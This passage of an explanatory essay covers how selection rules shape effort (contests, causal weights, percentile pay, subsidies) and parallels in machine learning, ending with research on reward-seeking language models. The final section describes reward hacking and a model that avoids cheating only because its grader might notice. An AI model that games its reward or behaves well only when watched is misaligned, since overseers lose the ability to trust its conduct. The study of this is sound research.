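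We can put both sides of the argument into the example with identical candidates. Let each unit of effort have a value of v beyond the contest, to the candidate or to others. If everyone reaches a bar b, the average total benefit is

0.1 − b² + vb,

where 0.1 is the value of the chance of a place and b² is the cost of effort. The best bar is v/2, up to the limit of 0.316 above which candidates start to drop out. If effort only changes rank, v is zero and the decision maker should draw lots with no bar. If v is 0.4, the bar should be 0.2, which asks for less effort than she could get. Only when v is above about 0.63 should she aim for as much total effort as possible.

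The top-only rule does badly on either view. Its total benefit is only 0.1v, because candidates' net benefit from the contest is zero. A lottery with no bar does better when v is below 1, and a lottery with a bar at 0.316 does better at any positive v. The wasteful-effort objection therefore supports weaker competition in this case, but not a rule under which a few people work as hard as they can and the rest give up. It also doesn't justify weights that lead students to avoid useful tuition, since those students are putting effort into being less well prepared.

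The difference between effort that builds skill and effort that only improves rank matters more over repeated rounds. If a unit of skill is worth u in each round and a share r carries over to the next, its total value v is u/(1 − r). With u at 0.05, lowering r from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces v from 0.5 to 0.1 and the best bar from 0.25 to 0.05. Effort that only improves rank leaves nothing to carry over, so candidates have to repeat it in the next contest.

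## Selection rules that protect the incentive to improve

When effort builds lasting skills, a decision maker has good reason to change a rule that discourages effort. Threshold lotteries, handicaps and grouped scholarships change how candidates compete. A regulator could instead let a college choose its own weights and forbid only those that make applicants' outcomes worse.

### A limit on the published weights

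Vo and colleagues propose a condition of this kind. In their model, a rule with weights θ changes every candidate's outcome by γθ·EEᵀθ*, where θ* lists the true causal weights and E records how effort moves each feature. The regulator requires that

cos(θ, EEᵀθ*) > 0.

The angle between the published weights and the weights that would produce the most improvement must be less than 90 degrees. Under any rule that meets this condition, candidates end up with better outcomes than if they had ignored the rule.

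In the remedial tuition example, the college's optimal weights were 0.768 on the exam and −0.640 on tuition. The cosine for these weights is −0.31, so the regulator would forbid them. The table shows the college's best choice under this condition and under stricter ones that demand a minimum improvement.

| Improvement required | Exam weight | Tuition weight | Average outcome of admitted students |
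|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.768 | −0.640 | 1.562 |
| Just above 0 | 0.928 | −0.371 | 1.486 |
| 0.1 | 0.981 | −0.193 | 1.370 |
| 0.2 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.200 |

The college loses only 0.076 under the basic condition, but the condition achieves little because students still avoid tuition and their extra work for the exam barely makes up for it. The college loses a further 0.116 for the first 0.1 of required improvement and another 0.170 for the next 0.1. A regulator who wants students to take more tuition has to demand an improvement of more than 0.2.

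The regulator needs the causal weights to check the condition, but an ordinary regression can estimate them very inaccurately. Under the assumptions used earlier to interpret the tuition figures, a regression on all students would give weights of 1.25 for the exam and −1.88 for tuition, because students who have had more tuition are weaker in ways nobody records. If the regulator mistook these for causal weights, it would calculate a cosine of 0.96 for the harmful rule, which would then easily meet the condition.

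### Finding the causal weights from admitted students

Economists often deal with hidden causes by looking for something that shifts the features but is unrelated to those causes. Changes in the published weights seem ideal for this. If a college publishes different weights each year, applicants change what they work on, and the college can compare the change in average features with the change in average outcomes.

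This works if the college sees every applicant's outcome, but it sees only the outcomes of admitted students, and changing the weights also changes who gets in. If the college moves from the exam-only rule to its optimal rule, the average outcome of admitted students rises from 1.200 to 1.562, although every applicant ends up 0.366 worse off. The average rises because the college now admits people with stronger hidden qualities, but the college could easily conclude that cutting tuition had helped.

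Vo and colleagues solve this by comparing two rounds whose weights all differ by the same factor. Suppose the college publishes weights of 0.384 and −0.320 one year and doubles both the next. This leaves the ranking unchanged, so the college admits the same kinds of people, and their hidden qualities cancel out when the two rounds are compared. But applicants respond twice as strongly. Exam scores rise by another 0.384, tuition falls by another 0.320, and the average outcome falls by 0.083.

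That fall is enough to show that the rule is harmful. To separate the effects of the features, the college needs more pairs of rounds, each with a different mix of weights. Suppose it also tries the exam alone, with a weight of 0.5 and then 1. Exam scores rise by 0.5 and outcomes by 0.1, so each exam point adds 0.2 to outcomes. The exam therefore accounts for +0.077 of the earlier change of −0.083, and tuition accounts for the other −0.160, so each unit of tuition adds 0.5 to outcomes.

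In simulations, this method's estimates converged to the true causal weights, while those from the two standard methods remained biased. But if applicants care only about getting a place and not about their score, the two rounds will look the same and the college will learn nothing from them.

### Why several colleges have to coordinate

With more than one college, each applicant responds to all the rules she cares about and can accept only one offer. Suppose college A doubles its weights in the second round, while college B switches from rewarding exams to rewarding coursework. A makes offers to the same kinds of applicants as before, but B makes offers to different ones, which changes the group that accepts A's offers. This biases A's comparison again, even though A changed its own weights correctly.

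Vo and colleagues therefore propose a protocol in which all the colleges rescale their weights in the same pair of rounds, though each can choose its own weights and scaling factor. In a simulation with two colleges, both recovered the true causal weights when they coordinated. In another with three, two coordinated while the third followed its own schedule. When the third joined them, its estimates became much more accurate and the other two colleges' estimates also improved.

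A college has little reason to take part voluntarily, because it can find the rule that suits it best without the causal weights, by trying different weights and recording how its admitted students do. So the regulator would probably have to make the protocol compulsory.

Once a college has the causal weights, the simplest way to comply is to publish them, because they can never make outcomes worse in this model. In the simulation with two colleges, the first college's admitted students averaged 2.529 with its optimal weights and 2.506 with its estimate of the causal ones. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.03, so any loss from complying was too small to detect. The loss could be much larger where a feature like tuition exists.

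### A ladder of levels

The regulator's condition concerns which features candidates work on and assumes that they improve those features honestly. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, by Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, shows how repeated decisions can make honest effort worthwhile even when gaming is easier.

Their candidates climb a ladder. In each round, a candidate moves up if her score reaches the bar for the next level, moves down if it falls below the bar for her own, and otherwise stays where she is. Higher levels bring larger rewards. Improvement costs c⁺ per point and gaming costs c⁻, which is less. A share γ of her skill survives to the next round (earlier, γ was the value of a point of score), while gamed points disappear. A reward of 1 in the next round is worth β to her now. No arrangement of bars can make her improve unless

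(1 − βγ)c⁺ < c⁻.

Suppose that β and γ are both 0.8, and that improvement costs 0.8 per point and gaming costs 0.4. A candidate who games to score one point higher in every round has to do so again each time, at a total discounted cost of 0.4/(1 − 0.8) = 2. If she improves instead, the cost is 0.8 in the first round and 0.16 in each later round to replace the fifth of a point that she forgets, for a discounted total of 1.44. Spread evenly over the rounds, improvement costs 0.288 per round and gaming costs 0.4, so the condition holds. If improvement cost 1.5 per point, the costs per round would be 0.54 and 0.4, and she would always prefer to game.

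Even when the condition holds, a single bar may leave many people out. Suppose the costs are the same, the bar is 5, and passing it is worth 1 in each round.

| Starting skill | Response |
|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | Improves to 5 and stays there |
| 2.5 to 3 | Games once, then gives up |
| Below 2.5 | Does nothing |

A candidate with a skill of 2.8 would gain 0.04 over her lifetime by improving to 5 and staying there, but 0.12 by gaming once. By the next round, her skill has dropped to 2.24. She would now have to give up 1.10 to game for a reward of 1, so she stops.

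A ladder can reach all of these candidates if higher levels also help people learn, for instance through better teaching. Suppose each level above the lowest adds another 0.1 to a candidate's skill each round. If the bars are 0.5 apart, this help exactly replaces what she forgets at each level, so she can stay there without further effort. Moving up one level honestly costs her 0.4, once. Gaming the same step costs only 0.2 at first, but the gap in her skill shrinks by just a fifth each round. She has to keep gaming to cover what remains, which brings the total cost to 0.56.

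Someone who starts at 0 will therefore climb honestly to 5 in ten steps, provided that each promotion adds at least 0.08 to her reward in every later round. The reward at the top level then needs to be only 0.8, compared with 1 for passing the single bar. Much of this result is due to the teaching, which adds one point of skill per round at the top level. Somebody has to provide that teaching.

Huang and colleagues explain that if the bars are too far apart, the help at each level does not make up for forgetting, and candidates have to keep working to stay where they are. If the bars are too close together, a candidate can game her way past one and rely on the better teaching to lift her skill above it afterwards. Their proof that evenly spaced bars work also requires a higher cost of gaming than the basic condition does, at least 0.38 in this example.

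The designer has to know how patient candidates are, how quickly they forget and how hard they find it to improve, and some errors in these estimates greatly reduce her payoff. Huang and colleagues simulated candidates whose starting points came from American credit scores. When the designer overestimated skill retention by 10 per cent, she lost 82 per cent of her payoff and every candidate ended up gaming. Underestimating retention by 30 per cent barely reduced her payoff. Overestimating patience by 10 per cent reduced it by 33 per cent. A cautious designer should assume that people forget quickly and care little about the future.

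When the ladder works, it does not harm selection, because nobody games the scores, so they reflect real skill. But the model doesn't limit how many people can reach the top. That suits professional certificates or credit ratings, where one person's success takes nothing from another. If the top level had only a few places, the bar for reaching it would depend on the competition, and weak candidates could again decide that it was out of reach.

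### Targets within reach

A decision maker who sets several bars also has to decide where to put them. The right place for even a single bar depends on where people start. Haghtalab and colleagues give an example in which candidates all score zero on one visible feature and vary widely on another, although both features matter equally. A bar on the sum of the two motivates only the few who are near it. A bar on the first feature alone can motivate everyone, because they are all the same distance from it.

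*Setting Fair Incentives to Maximize Improvement* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2022) studies how to place several targets, such as school projects of different difficulty. Each candidate has a starting skill and a limit on how much she can improve. She works towards the nearest target above her starting skill, or does nothing if she can't reach it.

Suppose A starts at 0 and B at 2, and each can improve by up to 3.

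| Targets | A's improvement | B's improvement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 and 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 and 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Adding an easy target at 1 to the target at 3 halves the total improvement, because A stops at 1. The best pair of targets is 2 and 5. The target at 2 helps A without tempting B to stop early, because B gets no credit for a level she has already reached.

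Ahmadi and colleagues show that the decision maker needs to consider placing targets only at someone's starting skill or at the furthest point someone can reach. A target anywhere else can move up without losing anyone, and the people aiming for it then improve more. Because only these positions need checking, the best set of targets is quick to compute, even for large groups. A random sample of candidates is enough to place the targets well, but the decision maker must still know how far people can improve, which is harder to find out than where they start.

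Targets that suit one group can hold back another. Suppose everyone can improve by up to 1 point. One group has members at 1, 3 and 5, and the other has members at 1.9, 3.9 and 5.9. The first group does best with targets at 2, 4 and 6, and the second with targets at 2.9, 4.9 and 6.9. If the school sets all six targets, everyone in the first group still improves by 1 point, but everyone in the second group stops after improving by 0.1.

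Ahmadi and colleagues prove that when everyone has the same limit, some placement of targets gives each of g groups at least 1/(16g³) of what it could achieve with targets designed for it alone. For two groups, this guarantee is less than 1 per cent, and no guarantee can exceed half. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (Naggita, 2026) still lists narrowing that gap as an open problem. If the groups have different limits, no such guarantee is possible.

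The warning about easy targets depends on candidates stopping at the first one they reach. On a ladder like the one Huang and colleagues describe, an easy first level may lead people on to the next. The model also leaves out gaming. For selection, the main drawback of targets is that people bunch at them. With a single target at 3, A and B both finish at 3, and a college with one place would have to choose between them by starting skill or by lot.

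### Pay by percentile among similar starters

If the decision maker does not know how far candidates can improve, she can judge each candidate against similar ones. *Pay for Percentile* (Barlevy and Neal, 2009) describes a bonus for teachers based on this principle. The school authority groups pupils who start the year at the same level in similar classes. At the end of the year, it ranks the pupils within each group and pays each teacher a bonus proportional to the sum of her pupils' percentile ranks.

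A pupil at the 70th percentile has done better than 70 per cent of the pupils who started at the same level, so his teacher has in effect won 70 per cent of a large number of small contests. Every pupil's contests carry the same prize, so the teacher has no special reason to concentrate on pupils near a pass mark, as teachers in Chicago seem to have done.

The right prize for winning a contest is R/h(0), where R is the value of one more unit of teaching and h(0) is how much that unit raises the chance of winning when both teachers work equally hard. If a unit is worth $2 and raises the chance by 4 percentage points, the prize should be $50, because 4 per cent of $50 is $2. The authority could estimate h(0) by giving a few randomly chosen pupils extra teaching and seeing how much more often they win.

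Barlevy and Neal prove that teachers then do exactly as much as is worthwhile for each pupil. The proof assumes that teachers are equally able and that luck plays a large enough part in the results. Because the authority uses only ranks, it can set a completely new test every year, so teachers gain nothing by drilling pupils on old questions. They also can't raise the total paid in bonuses by lobbying for an easier test, though they could still gain by cheating outright.

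The scheme is much less useful for selection. Barlevy and Neal leave open how an authority could also use it to identify the most talented teachers. Using it to select pupils would cause a different problem, because the top pupil in the weakest group may know less than the bottom pupil in the strongest. A college that gave places to the top pupils in each group would reward progress but admit some applicants less well prepared than others it rejected.

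Two large experiments tested the scheme with teachers. In *Pay by Design*, Loyalka, Sylvia and colleagues (2015) randomised 216 primary schools in western China. Pay by percentile raised pupils' mathematics scores by 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations, and pupils at every level within the class gained. Bonuses based on a class's average score, or on its average gain over the year, had no significant effect. Pay by percentile had a significant effect only when the top bonus was about two months' salary instead of one.

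In Tanzania, a simpler scheme did at least as well as pay by percentile. Mbiti, Romero and Schipper (2023), in *Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs*, compared paying teachers by percentile with paying them for each skill a pupil mastered, from recognising numbers to multiplication. Each scheme ran in 60 schools, with another 60 for comparison. After two years, scores on the test that determined the bonuses were 0.13 standard deviations higher with pay by percentile and 0.22 higher with pay for skills (p = 0.097 for the difference). On a test that didn't affect bonuses, the gains were 0.04 and 0.10, and only the second was statistically significant.

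In the second year, pupils who started at the bottom gained about as much as the rest under fixed standards, although economists might have expected such standards to favour pupils close to meeting them. Setting several standards, some of them easy, probably gave teachers something to aim for with every child. The fixed-standards scheme also cost less to run, because the authority had to test pupils only once and did not need to match each child's scores over time. Mbiti and colleagues suggest that the difference between the schemes may also have arisen because teachers in the percentile scheme expected bonuses 18 per cent smaller.

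These results are more encouraging than those of the grouped scholarship in Malawi. That scheme paid pupils instead of teachers, and most pupils won nothing, whereas under pay by percentile the teacher earns a little more for every step up the ranking.

### Paying for improvement separately

A decision maker can also use the selection rule only to pick candidates and motivate them with a separate incentive. In *Incentive Mechanisms for Strategic Classification and Regression Problems*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) add a subsidy that makes improvement cheaper, such as a discount on tutoring.

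Suppose that passing a bar is worth 6 to a candidate, and that each point costs 3 to gain by improving and 2 by gaming. Candidates up to 3 points below the bar will all game. If a subsidy of 1.5 per point cuts the cost of improving to 1.5, they will improve instead, and so will candidates between 3 and 4 points below. The provider pays 3 in subsidy for a candidate who starts 2 points below the bar. Selection becomes more accurate because the candidates who pass now have the skill.

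A subsidy would change the tuition example even more. Suppose the government pays students 0.640 for each unit of tuition, measured in the same units as the score. This cancels the college's penalty, so nobody cuts tuition, and work for the exam still raises every applicant's outcome by 0.154. All applicants respond alike, so the ranking does not change and the college can keep its preferred weights. The average outcome of its admitted students rises from 1.562 to 1.882, whereas the regulator's condition would have lowered it to 1.486.

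The main drawback of a subsidy is its cost, because the government also pays for tuition that students would have taken anyway. The government must also know which activities improve outcomes. Jin and colleagues show that a decision maker always loses by subsidising gaming, but she could easily subsidise it by accident if a tutoring voucher pays for practice in exam tricks. Students might also sign up for subsidised classes and learn nothing in them. A decision maker who benefits from more accurate decisions may be willing to pay for a subsidy herself. Otherwise, a government can run the scheme and charge her for it.

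Rewarding measured gains avoids having to choose which activities to reward, but it gives candidates a reason to score low on the first test. If a school pays $10 for each point gained between two tests, a pupil who deliberately loses 5 points on the first earns an extra $50 without learning anything. Using gains to award places would be worse, because a pupil who rises from 1 to 3 would beat one who rises from 4 to 5, and a pupil who had hidden her ability could beat both.

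With yearly tests, each final score becomes the next starting score. If every point earns the same reward, a pupil who deliberately loses a point after the first test gives up $10 this year to gain $10 next year, so she ends up no better off. A prize for reaching a fixed gain is easier to exploit. A pupil who is going to miss the target this year loses nothing by doing even worse, and her lower score makes next year's prize easier to win. Loyalka and colleagues also note that contests based on gains can invite this gaming, but think it less of a concern when the bonus rises evenly with rank.

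The school could remove the temptation to do badly on the first test by also paying $10 for each point on that test. The two payments would then total $10 for each point of the final score. Pupils would have the same reason to learn, but the school would also pay them for everything they already knew. It could avoid this by measuring gains from a test that pupils took before they heard of the reward, as the researchers in Malawi did when they formed their groups. That works only once, because pupils who expect the scheme to continue will know that later tests count.

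## The same problem in machine learning

Competitive selection and machine learning share three problems. First, picking the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky errors, so a developer who picks the program with the highest test score can end up with a worse one than the score suggested. This happens even if the programs don't respond to the selection rule, unlike pupils, who might do badly on a first test if they expect a reward for gains. Second, training only the winning parts of a system leaves the other parts undeveloped. Third, a trained model may adapt its behaviour to what it predicts its grader will reward, much as a candidate adapts to a published rule.

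### Lucky errors and strict selection

Suppose a decision maker wants a high goal G but can see only a measure M, which includes an error ξ:

M = G + ξ.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) found that what happens to G as the decision maker selects more strictly on M depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur.

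In an example based on their model, true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the correlation between quality and score is about 0.94. The table shows the average quality of the selected group for three kinds of error.

| Share selected | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Top 1% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
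| Top 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.68 |

When errors are normally distributed, large ones are so rare that a very high score nearly always requires high quality. When errors are exponentially distributed, raising an already high cutoff removes the same proportion of candidates at every level of quality, so stricter selection does not improve the quality of those selected. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law.

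Under a strong Goodhart's law, stricter selection does harm. This happens here when errors follow a power law, in this example one where an error twice as large is only about 5.7 times rarer. If the bar is 1.1, a candidate of quality 1 needs an error of 0.1 to pass and one of quality 0 needs 1.1, so the better candidate is 400 times more likely to pass. If the bar is 10, they need errors of 9 and 10, and the better candidate is only 1.3 times more likely to pass. Most people who pass such a high bar do so through luck, and their average quality approaches that of the whole population.

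The scores of candidates who pass can even become misleading. With a bar of 2, passing candidates of quality 0 have an average score of 3.33, while those of quality 1 average 2.67, because the weaker candidates needed larger errors to pass. A decision maker who then picked the highest scorers from this group would tend to pick weaker candidates.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, when errors have heavy tails, it can be harmful to select a smaller share than

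√(1/ρ² − 1),

where ρ is the correlation between the goal and the measure. At a correlation of 0.9, this gives a limit of about 49 per cent. At 0.99 the limit is 14 per cent, and safely selecting the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995.

These figures are too strict to use as exact limits. In the power-law column, the formula gives a limit of 35 per cent, but average quality keeps rising until the decision maker selects only about the top 7 or 8 per cent. The figures also do not apply to normally distributed errors. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, the correlation within the top 1 per cent is still 0.54. This correlation falls further as selection gets stricter, but the average value of the goal keeps rising.

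The tail of the goal's distribution matters too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that a high score becomes an excellent guide to quality if exceptional quality is more common than exceptional error. If exceptional error is more common, sufficiently strict selection does harm, but possibly only at a strictness that few decision makers reach. In one of their examples, the harm starts when the decision maker picks about one option in four million.

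El-Mhamdi and Hoang get their worst result when the size of the largest errors depends on an option's true value. If the worst options have the heaviest-tailed errors, stricter selection can make the average true value of the selected options fall without limit. They illustrate a related danger with a simulated recommender system that changes what its user wants. The developer underestimates how much past content will shift the user's preferences, yet the test score and the true value have a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 versions of the algorithm. The version with the best test score has a true value of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that this simple simulation is not compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows how a test score that correlates well with the true value overall can still be misleading among the highest-scoring versions.

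To see why her selected group did worse than expected, a decision maker can split its average error into three parts. *Lost in the Funnel* (2026) gives a formula for doing this in ranking systems that filter candidates in stages. Suppose that scores are accurate on average for half of the candidates and 2 points too high for the other half, so that the average error for everyone is 1 point. If the second half supplies 80 per cent of those who pass the filter, this change in the mix adds 0.6. If the average error of those who pass in each half is also 1 point higher than the average for that half, that adds another 1. The selected group's scores are therefore 2.6 points too high on average, although nobody has tried to influence them.

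### The winner's curse in self-improving models

Some language models now rewrite their own instructions and keep the versions that score best. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured how much luck contributes to these apparent improvements. In each round, a Qwen model received its current instruction and four questions it had got wrong, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. The loop tested these on a small set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. It used the same test questions in every round, for up to 20 rounds. Hu and Tang also scored the resulting instructions on 600 questions that were not used for selection.

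Their model of a single round resembles the models of noisy contests. Let s be the standard deviation of the new versions' true effects and e the standard deviation of the errors that differ between them. If the effects and errors are normal, the best-scoring of four versions leads the average version on the test by

1.03·√(s² + e²).

Only a share s²/(s² + e²) of this lead is real. Suppose s is 2 percentage points and e depends on the number of questions, within the range Hu and Tang found.

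| Questions | Error, e | Lead on the test | Real lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.6 points | 6.1 points | 0.7 points |
| 256 | 1.4 points | 2.5 points | 1.7 points |

Compared with the smaller test, the larger one more than doubles the real lead but shrinks the lead the developer sees by more than half. A developer who chose between them by apparent progress would wrongly choose the smaller one.

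A new version can be truly better than the other new versions and still be no better than the current one. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but in later rounds only 4 to 39 per cent of new versions were better than the version they would replace. A harmful version passes the test only if error makes it look better than the current one. If a version lowers accuracy by one standard deviation of the error, it has a 16 per cent chance of scoring higher than the current version, and when it does, it appears to raise accuracy by about half a standard deviation.

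Hu and Tang then ran a larger study with a plan they had fixed in advance. They used models of two sizes and three kinds of task: sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' queries (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). When the selection test had 16 questions, the final score on it was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the 600 other questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

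The larger test led to more real improvement only on TREC, where the smaller model gained 24.2 points with 256 questions and 13.7 with 16, and the larger model gained 20.4 and 14.0. On GSM8K, nothing worked well and the number of questions made no clear difference. On Banking77, loops with 16 questions ended 0.6 points below where they started, a difference that could be due to chance, although their scores on the selection test had risen by 12.5 points.

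Requiring stronger evidence before accepting a change seems a natural response. In theory, if the average new version lowers the score by 5 points and true effects vary as much as independent measurement errors, a loop should accept only measured gains above 5 points. Hu and Tang compared accepting any measured gain with three stricter rules.

- A statistical test accepted a change only if the measured gain was unlikely to be due to chance.
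- A Bayesian rule used an earlier trial to estimate how much of the measured gain was real.
- A select-then-confirm rule chose the best version on half of the questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half.

None of them clearly improved the final result. With 16 questions, loops using the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points lower on average than loops that accepted any gain, and those using select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points lower, though neither difference was statistically significant. The statistical test lowered the two models' scores on TREC by 7.4 and 12.3 points because it rejected too many real improvements.

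The simple rule may have done so well partly because it becomes stricter by accident. Once a version has won with a lucky score, later versions have to beat that score on the same questions. This protects the loop from some harmful changes but may also block useful ones. Hu and Tang found a pattern consistent with this explanation but did not isolate its effect.

The problem also affects GEPA, an instruction optimiser that many developers use. When GEPA used 16 questions to choose between versions, it appeared to improve a newer Qwen model by 38.8 points on TREC, but the real gain was 19.2. When Hu and Tang started GEPA from its own best program, it appeared to gain 25.0 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were only 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77.

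A developer can correct the reported gain more easily than the selection. Hu and Tang scored the first and latest instructions on 64 questions the loop had never used. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. It required about a tenth more testing in a loop with 16 questions. The remaining error is still as large as many of the gains, so showing an improvement of a few points would take several hundred questions.

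### Experts that get no practice

These errors can all occur without the rejected options getting worse. In some neural networks, however, selection also determines which parts get trained. Many large language models use a mixture of experts, a design in which only a few of the network's blocks, called experts, process each token (a word or part of a word). A router scores the experts and sends each token to those with the highest scores, and only those experts learn from that token.

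In 2017, Noam Shazeer and colleagues observed that routers tend to settle on the same few experts. The favoured experts train faster, so the router picks them even more. Suppose two experts start with skills of 0.51 and 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each update closes a tenth of the gap to 1. If the router always picks the better one, their skills after 20 updates are 0.94 and 0.50. If it alternates between them, both reach about 0.83. Always picking the better expert widens the difference between them from 0.01 to 0.44 and leaves average skill 0.11 lower than alternating does.

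Developers counter this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the quantity that training minimises. A common version is

N·Σ fᵢPᵢ,

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i processes and Pᵢ is its average routing probability. With four experts, the penalty is 1 if all of them share the work equally and 4 if one does everything. Like a handicap in a contest, it has a cost for selection, because the router may have to send a token to an expert that handles it less well.

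Two newer methods reduce this drawback. In 2024, DeepSeek gave each expert in its V3 model an adjustable bonus, which falls slightly at each training step if the expert is overused and rises if it is underused. The bonuses affect which experts process a token but not how much weight each chosen expert's output gets. If each bonus moves by 0.001 per step, a gap of 0.1 between the scores of an overused expert and an underused one closes after 50 steps. DeepSeek also kept a very small penalty. The Qwen3 models of 2025 kept the penalty but applied it across a large batch of text instead of each small portion, so an expert can specialise in computer code, for example, as long as the other experts are used enough on the rest of the batch.

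Balancing is therefore simpler for experts than for people, because an underused expert starts to learn as soon as it receives tokens, whereas a discouraged student has to believe that more study will help her. Developers balance use so that every expert learns something useful, but forcing all of them to process the same mixture of text could prevent them from specialising.

### Rare answers under reinforcement learning

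Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs, can produce a similar imbalance between ways of solving a problem. Suppose that a model answers a mathematics question by method A 60 per cent of the time and by method B 10 per cent of the time, both correctly, and gets it wrong in the remaining 30 per cent. Training rewards every correct answer equally. In a simple version of the method, the update to the score behind each option is

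p(r − r̄),

where p is the option's probability, r is its reward and r̄ is the average reward. In the first step, the score rises by 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for A and by only 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 for B. The model uses A more often, so A gets more of the training.

| | Before training | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 60% | 88% |
| Method B | 10% | 6% |
| Wrong answer | 30% | 5% |

The model now answers correctly about 95 per cent of the time, up from 70, but it uses B less often, even though B was always correct. Suppose that only B can solve another question and that the same probabilities apply. With ten attempts, the model's chance of solving it at least once falls from 65 to 47 per cent. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls processes of this general kind "rich-get-richer dynamics".

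A trait can also spread without contributing to reward, if it tends to appear in successful answers. Suppose half of all answers begin with a long plan, and 60 per cent of these are correct, compared with 40 per cent of the rest. If training makes each answer more common in proportion to its reward, the share with a plan rises from 50 to 60 per cent, even if planning did nothing to produce the correct answers. The Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, gives the same result. It says that the change in a trait's average equals the trait's covariance with success divided by average success, which here is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

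*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies this equation to language models. In a small artificial example, the reward depended only on the quality of an action. An unrewarded trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when it was negatively correlated. But if no available action displayed the trait, training could not change it. This is the extreme case of method B, because training cannot reward an answer that the model never gives.

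Researchers disagree about how much this narrows real models. Yang Yue and colleagues' 2025 paper, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when they had one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when they had many. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had mostly made the models better at finding answers they could already reach, and had reduced the number of problems they could solve given enough attempts.

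Other researchers found the opposite after longer and more varied training. In *ProRL*, also from 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a model for over 2,000 steps, with measures to keep its answers varied. The trained model solved some problems that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it made. Counting success after many attempts can also overstate the original model's ability, because wrong reasoning sometimes leads to a right answer. When Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted only answers with correct reasoning, the trained models stayed ahead even with many attempts.

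These findings are compatible if the effect depends on how the model is trained. A short run that rewards whatever already works can crowd out method B, while a longer run that keeps producing unusual answers gives rare methods more chances to earn a reward. The worked example has no way to keep producing unusual answers and allows only two methods, so it shows how narrowing can happen but not how common it is.

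### Creators who compete for exposure

Recommender systems combine a learning algorithm with people who choose what to produce. Suppose three creators can each make videos about football or chess. Eighty viewers want football and 20 want chess, and the platform divides the viewers of each topic equally among the creators who cover it. If all three make football videos, each gets about 27 viewers. A creator who switched to chess would get only 20, so nobody switches and the chess viewers have nothing to watch, even though two creators would be enough to serve everyone.

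In *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* (2023), Fan Yao and colleagues studied payment rules that give more to creators whose content suits viewers better and never reduce total pay when someone's content improves. They proved that such rules can lead creators to crowd into popular topics, depriving viewers of a fixed fraction of the benefit they could have had.

They proposed a family of rules that avoid this. In the simplest, the best creator for each viewer is paid only for her lead over the second best. Two equally good football creators would earn nothing from football viewers, because either could replace the other. If all three creators made football videos, one could earn 20 by switching to chess, so both audiences would have something to watch. Creators are paid for what they add, but they can suddenly lose income when a close rival appears. In the example, the third creator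 earns nothing whichever topic she chooses, and a real creator in her position might leave.

In another 2023 paper, *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?*, Yao and colleagues proved that showing viewers their best matches causes only a small loss if the platform offers each viewer enough options and viewers' choices are partly random. The randomness gives creators who are not the best match some chance of an audience, much as luck gives weaker candidates a chance in a contest.

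While both 2023 papers concern what creators make, *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (Yao et al., 2024) concerns how much they produce. It finds, in theory and in data, that a platform satisfies viewers best in the short run by showing almost only the content it already expects them to like, but creators then produce less and the pool of content becomes poorer. If the platform also tries out content whose appeal is less certain, viewers are slightly less satisfied at first but creators produce more.

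This conflict is the closest parallel in machine learning to a college that admits the strongest applicants and discourages the rest. When the algorithm selects the best content for today's viewers, it also affects what content will be available tomorrow. Unlike an unused expert, a creator with no viewers can stop working because she expects none next month either.

### Models that respond to their grader

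A language model may also respond to what it expects a rule to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader is usually the automated process that scores the model's outputs in training, but it may also be a test or a monitor.

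Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which means getting a high reward by doing something the designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a program that learned to spin a boat in circles in a racing game because this earned points. The program was hacking its reward but had no concept of a grader. A model that considers cheating on a programming test and decides against it only because the grader might notice is seeking reward without hacking it.

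A developer can't detect reward-seeking just by checking whether a model behaves well, because a model that follows the grader acts the same as one that follows the developer whenever the grader and developer favour the same behaviour. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about their graders. They wrote thousands of artificial articles, memos and transcripts describing what a grader and a rival authority preferred, then trained copies of the model on them. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of computer code and users preferred another, while the other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

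If f is one of the two styles, the measure of reward-seeking is

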